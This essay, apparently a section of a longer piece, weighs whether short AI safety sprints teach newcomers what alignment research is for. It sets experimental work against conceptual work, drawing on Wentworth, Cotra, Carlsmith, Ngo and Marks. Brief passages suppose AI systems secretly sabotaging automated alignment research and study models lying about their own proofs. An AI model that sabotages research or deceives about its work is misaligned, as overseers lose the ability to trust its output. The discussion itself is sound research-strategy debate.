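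A participant in another course wrote in *Thread*, a forum discussion of AGI Safety Fundamentals, that the course was great for learning about the field's problems and proposed solutions, but that it didn't change their mind much because it spent little time on arguments for and against AI being an existential risk. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that people can learn what a field works on without learning the reasons for that work.

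A study could not simply mark participants' answers right or wrong, because researchers disagree about what alignment work is. *PSA*, a 2026 post, argues that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. It lists the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind and a few others as exceptions, and treats evaluations, AI control, policy and demonstrations as indirect. One commenter replied that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, counting research on interpretability, honesty and the behavior of existing models. *Hollow Proofs*, the sprint project on whether models lie about their own proofs, probably counts as alignment research by the commenter's standard but not by the post's.

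But a study could measure whether people's answers change. An organizer with more applicants than places could assign the places at random and offer everyone else a place at an event six months later. Everyone would answer the same questions when they applied and again just before the later event:

- Which three problems would alignment research have to solve?
- Which of these 12 project descriptions are alignment research, which are another kind of AI safety, and which are neither?
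- How would you divide 100 researchers among these directions, and how do you think people in the field would divide them?
- In the diamond problem, why doesn't more training data of the same kind help?

The two halves of the question about 100 researchers come from a finding in AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. Alignment researchers were good at predicting which directions their colleagues considered promising, but they generally didn't think that current research covered the plausible approaches well. Researchers can therefore know what their field favors without agreeing with it. If participants changed their guess about the field but not their own division of the 100 researchers, the sprint would have taught them what other researchers value without changing what they value themselves.

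The question about the diamond tests whether someone who leaves out a hard problem understands it. If they can explain the difficulty, they chose to leave it out; otherwise, they may never have come across it.

If half of the people on the waiting list named at least one problem that nobody can test quickly, but only 35 percent of participants did, detecting that difference reliably would take about 170 answers from each group. Roughly half of those who came to the Bogotá hub answered Apart's survey afterwards, so at a similar response rate the organizer would need about 350 people in each group. Apart's September 2026 sprint drew enough sign-ups for that, although people who sign up and never come would make the result less clear.

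The organizer could also give half the teams a brief on a conceptual problem. If those participants came to see alignment as conceptual and the others as experimental, they would be learning what the field is from the brief. If both groups' views changed in the same way, the cause would more likely be their shared format, talks or mentors.

### Alice, Bob and Carol

*The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) makes the fullest argument that researchers end up working on easy problems whether or not those problems matter most. It compares them to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth assumes that most of the field is doing this and says he isn't trying to convince people who disagree. He uses three invented newcomers to explain how it happens.

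Alice and Bob have similar training, and both join a program like AI Safety Camp or MATS, a mentored research program. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges between them. He gets some small results and feels he is making progress, so he stays and funders keep paying him. If this happens often enough, most of the people left in alignment research will be working on problems that produce visible results.

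Neither of them has changed their mind about what matters. Suppose 100 newcomers start out evenly divided between hard and easy problems, and half of those on hard problems leave. The share working on hard problems falls from 50 percent to 33 percent, even though nobody changed their opinion. A survey would make it look as if the program had persuaded people, unless it also included those who left for other jobs, as Alice did.

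Carol's thinking does change. She starts on the same problem as Alice and realizes that tampering with the sensors could make a failure undetectable. She briefly wonders whether she could do without reliable sensors, sees no way to begin and goes back to something easier. She justifies this later, perhaps by saying that the problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, or that the easier version is still useful progress. Wentworth thinks that most people in her position don't consider whether the switch is justified, because everyone around them treats their work as useful.

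His evidence for Carol is mostly his own observation, but he also mentions a workshop in which people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* in one go. Participants apparently kept adding an assumption that made the puzzle easier and claiming it was impossible otherwise. A puzzle is a good test of this habit because its designer knows a solution exists. In research, nobody knows whether a solution exists, so someone who drops a hard question may be right to do so.

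Carol is a better model of a sprint participant than Alice. Alice needed months to learn that she had no way forward, and a weekend team on the same problem would barely finish the reading. Carol turns away from the problem within seconds, which can happen in a program of any length, but a deadline gives participants a respectable reason to do so.

Ángel Tenorio, who mentored teams in Mexico, was most pleased to see them arrive at questions "they could realistically tackle over a weekend". Guiding teams to such questions is good mentoring, but it can also lead them to forget the original question. A mentor could guard against this by having the team write down which part of the problem it has left out.

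One reader of the essay doubted that Carol's behavior was common, arguing that alignment researchers reward people who point out a new and important difficulty. That is plausible on a forum whose readers know the problem well, but less likely at a hackathon where judges score teams on whether they solved a concrete problem.

Wentworth concedes that the easy problems could be the right ones. The mechanism he describes would favor people who work on easy problems in either case, so it doesn't show that the field has chosen badly. It only means that a topic's popularity is weak evidence of its importance.

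He blames recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, and would rather recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc, who he says tend to see a way into the hard problems at once. He has tried training people without that background and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. If he is right, giving most newcomers a few more weeks would achieve little. The AI Safety Camp project on trust is some evidence against this, although Abram Demski taught its participants, who may also have been unusually well prepared.

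### In defense of experiments

Newcomers who leave a sprint believing that the field mostly does interpretability and evaluations have roughly the same view as many experienced people. The people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, black-box evaluations (tests that don't look inside the model) and governance. They didn't agree on what mistakes the movement had made, but one of the more common answers was that it had relied too much on theoretical argument.

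Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, took a similar position in a 2022 discussion, two years before Wentworth's essay. She expected experiments to make up the vast majority of the technical work needed to prevent an AI takeover. She was skeptical of most of the theory she had seen, except the Alignment Research Center's, and she disclosed that the center's founder was her husband.

But Cotra's preference for experiments was conditional on researchers already agreeing with her about what the problem is. She also thought a lot of empirical safety work was less useful than it could be, partly because the people doing it saw the problem differently and worked on difficulties she considered less central.

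For newcomers, that condition matters more than the preference. Someone who hears about AI safety on Friday evening and picks a question on Saturday morning has had no time to form a view of the problem. By Cotra's standard, the weekend's experiment may be a good exercise, but it is unlikely to address the right difficulty. Someone who has already taken a course is in a better position. This is a reason to put the reading first, even if nearly all the important work is experimental.

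A course can also teach students about a problem while they run experiments on it. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, describes his university class in *Learnings from AI safety course so far*. At every lecture, a group of students presents a small experiment on that day's topic, which connects each result to a larger question. One of the first was about emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly more widely. Barak says the experiments are working well, though this is a teacher's impression partway through a semester.

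Cotra also argued that early experiments can look boring and still be valuable, because researchers are building skills and tools they will need for more capable systems. That is the best argument for short projects as training, and some of the skills carry over. For instance, looking for a useless model that would get a perfect score on a benchmark is good practice for attacking a proposed solution to the diamond problem. A weekend project gives much less practice at staying with a question for weeks without any sign of progress, as Alice was trying to do.

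Another reason to start with experiments, according to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is that people are better at judging them than conceptual research. He compares most empirical alignment research to ordinary science, where one can ask whether a result is interesting and whether a hypothesis fits the data. Conceptual researchers can't settle disputes with such tests or with formal proof. They have to rely on thinking about the question, as people do in philosophy and in predictions about the distant future, where they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

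Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* is about work done by AI systems. He hopes that evaluation methods developed through automated experiments could help people trust AI systems with conceptual research. He thinks this has a real chance of working, but that it could fail if the systems secretly sabotage the research or if people run out of time.

This argument gives someone entering the field in 2026 a reason to start with experiments, because the results can show a beginner that they are wrong. But if AI systems take over experiments first, the field will need people to judge conceptual arguments for longer than it needs them to run experiments, and building a benchmark gives little practice at that kind of judgment. So even if Carlsmith is right about the order in which to automate research, it doesn't follow that newcomers should learn only experimental work.

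### Theorists who disagree about theory

Wentworth praised ILIAD, an alignment theory conference, as a rare gathering of people working on the right problems. One of its organizers was flattered but objected to his dismissal of nearly everyone else. The organizer thought that research on debate and other forms of oversight was vitally important, and that alarming demonstrations probably influence policy more than a long conceptual essay. The organizer still believes that theory is neglected and may be crucial. But it may also come too late, and if it succeeds, it will have to engage with ordinary engineering.

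Adam Shai, another researcher who disagrees with much of the mainstream approach, pointed out that it is easy to fool oneself with a beautiful idea, and that turning the idea into an experiment or a model is one of the main ways to find out whether one has done so. A newcomer working alone on a theory of agency could spend a month on an error that a small test would have exposed in an afternoon.

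One reply in the same discussion was that both kinds of research are valuable, but an extra person adds more by working on theory, because so few people do. This is compatible with what the ILIAD organizer said. It is also hard for a beginner to act on, because how much they would add depends on whether they can do theory.

Another participant had explained the major obstacles to aligning advanced AI to tens or hundreds of newcomers. As far as this person could tell, almost all of them went on to pursue research that would fail because of those obstacles. If so, a Friday evening lecture will not be enough to change what people work on. But nobody recorded what the newcomers had understood, and some may have followed the argument and rejected it. The diamond question in the proposed study is meant to distinguish them from newcomers who did not follow it.

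### How the meaning of alignment research shifts

In August 2026, Richard Ngo, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, argued that the term "alignment research" had lost most of its meaning. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) is a history of how work under that name helped the leading companies build more capable AI.

One of its examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI project from 2021 that let a language model browse the internet. Ngo remembers a colleague presenting it as alignment work, arguing roughly that a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. Ngo believes that ChatGPT later inherited much of WebGPT's code, and ChatGPT's success brought many billions of dollars into AI development.

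In the comments, he suggested sorting research by its distance from the problem. Some work tackles the hard parts of alignment directly, some is supposed to make that direct work possible, and some is supposed to support the preparations. In what he calls a very stylized history, the researcher Paul Christiano began with the hard parts and then moved to preparatory experiments at OpenAI, which people came to see as typical alignment research. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, scaled up the models those experiments needed, and people came to see him as typical of those who cared about alignment.

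Something similar could happen to a newcomer in a single weekend. Suppose an organizer cares about the diamond problem. One team builds a benchmark for methods of extracting what a model knows, another builds a tool that writes questions for such benchmarks, and a third makes the tool run faster. Each team can claim that its project helps with the step before it. If the third team wins, its members may go home thinking they have seen typical alignment research, without having heard of the diamond problem. A judge could guard against this by asking each team to explain, step by step, how its result would help with the original problem.

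Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight, disagreed with much of Ngo's essay. He argued that research should begin with simple methods because they provide a baseline. If a model trained using debate does better, for example, researchers need a baseline to tell whether the debate helped or the improvement came just from people rating the answers. Marks also thinks that visible progress protects researchers from illusory insights, and that Ngo overrates anyone's ability to recognize real progress by argument alone.

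Marks took seriously the possibility that people like him had made things worse, but wanted a more careful estimate of the good their work had done. Ngo replied that this would mean comparing the present with histories that never happened, which he doesn't think anyone can do reliably. Ngo's essay therefore supports the claim that people stretched the meaning of alignment better than the claim that empirical alignment research did more harm than good. Both men have a personal stake, since Marks does the kind of work being criticized and Ngo used to be part of the culture he now condemns.

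In his reply to Marks, Ngo praised experiments that tried to explain something surprising, such as early work on the circuits inside neural networks and research on why models sometimes generalize long after they have memorized their training data. He thinks researchers learn very little by asking only whether a method works. *Defining alignment research* similarly distinguishes engineering, which mainly aims to make things work, from science, which mainly aims to understand how they work.

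In a weekend, one team might test five defenses against jailbreaks and report which blocks the most attacks. Another might investigate why a single defense blocks one wording of a request but not another. Both projects would count as attack studies and might take equally long, but the second team is more likely to learn something that applies to the next model. Organizers who share Ngo's worry could ask teams for explanations while keeping the experiments and the deadline.

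### Credit for work that others can see

Raemon, another commenter on Ngo's essay, argued that AI companies already have good reasons to fix problems that are easy to see, so the world gains little if outsiders fix them slightly earlier. Extra years of thought about less obvious problems, in Raemon's view, could make a real difference. This argument would count against many sprint projects, since a jailbreak that a team can demonstrate in a weekend is a very visible problem.

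Someone else replied that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to want to fix it, but not obvious enough for governments to slow AI development until it is fixed. On this view, making a problem more visible is still useful, and short projects do this well. *Artificial Advocates*, the sprint project on fake public comments, could matter more to a regulator than to the company whose model wrote the comments.

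In early 2023, ACS, a research group in Prague, noticed several ways to get more out of language models and chose not to pursue them because they would have sped up AI progress. Jan Kulveit, who works with the group, says that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take, and that the group had trouble keeping staff and raising money, although its funding has grown since. Pursuing those methods might have made the group larger and better known.

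Newcomers can put a benchmark on a résumé, but not a good decision to abandon one, unless somebody accepts a report about it. A sprint could offer a small prize for the best account of why a team dropped a question. That would reward newcomers for what they learned and fit within the usual weekend.

### Which disagreements are about short programs

If every newcomer had a year for a first project and nothing else changed, Cotra and her critics would still disagree about whether experiments on present models reveal much about far more capable ones. Marks and Ngo would still disagree about what a decade of work inside AI companies has achieved. These disputes are about the value of empirical alignment research in general, so they are separate from arguments about short projects. Someone who considers benchmarks useless for aligning superintelligent AI should object as much to one that took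 a year as to one built at a hackathon.

Wentworth's argument about Alice and Bob would also still hold, because funders would still ask what their money bought after a year without results. The argument is about careers, and a weekend event matters to it only because it shows people early on what gets rewarded. The contests on conceptual problems suggest that funders can change what gets rewarded by paying for partial answers.

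Having a year to work would do most to address the complaint that people start building before they know what the work is for. A commenter on Ngo's essay made this complaint about AI control research. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, took up the subject for reasons that depended on its own view of the situation, and the commenter thinks many junior researchers copied the work without understanding those reasons. The commenter partly blames small grants and training programs that require people to start implementing something on "Day 3".

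The suggested alternative was for junior researchers to spend six weeks reading Redwood's posts and writing their thoughts, then two weeks proposing experiments that AI companies could run themselves. Eight weeks of preparation would not fit into a weekend or BlueDot's five-week sprint, and would take more than half of a three-month program. But part of the problem may be a misunderstanding. The commenter suspects that junior researchers are afraid to tell a mentor or funder they want to spend six weeks finding out why people do this work, and that many mentors would be glad to hear it.
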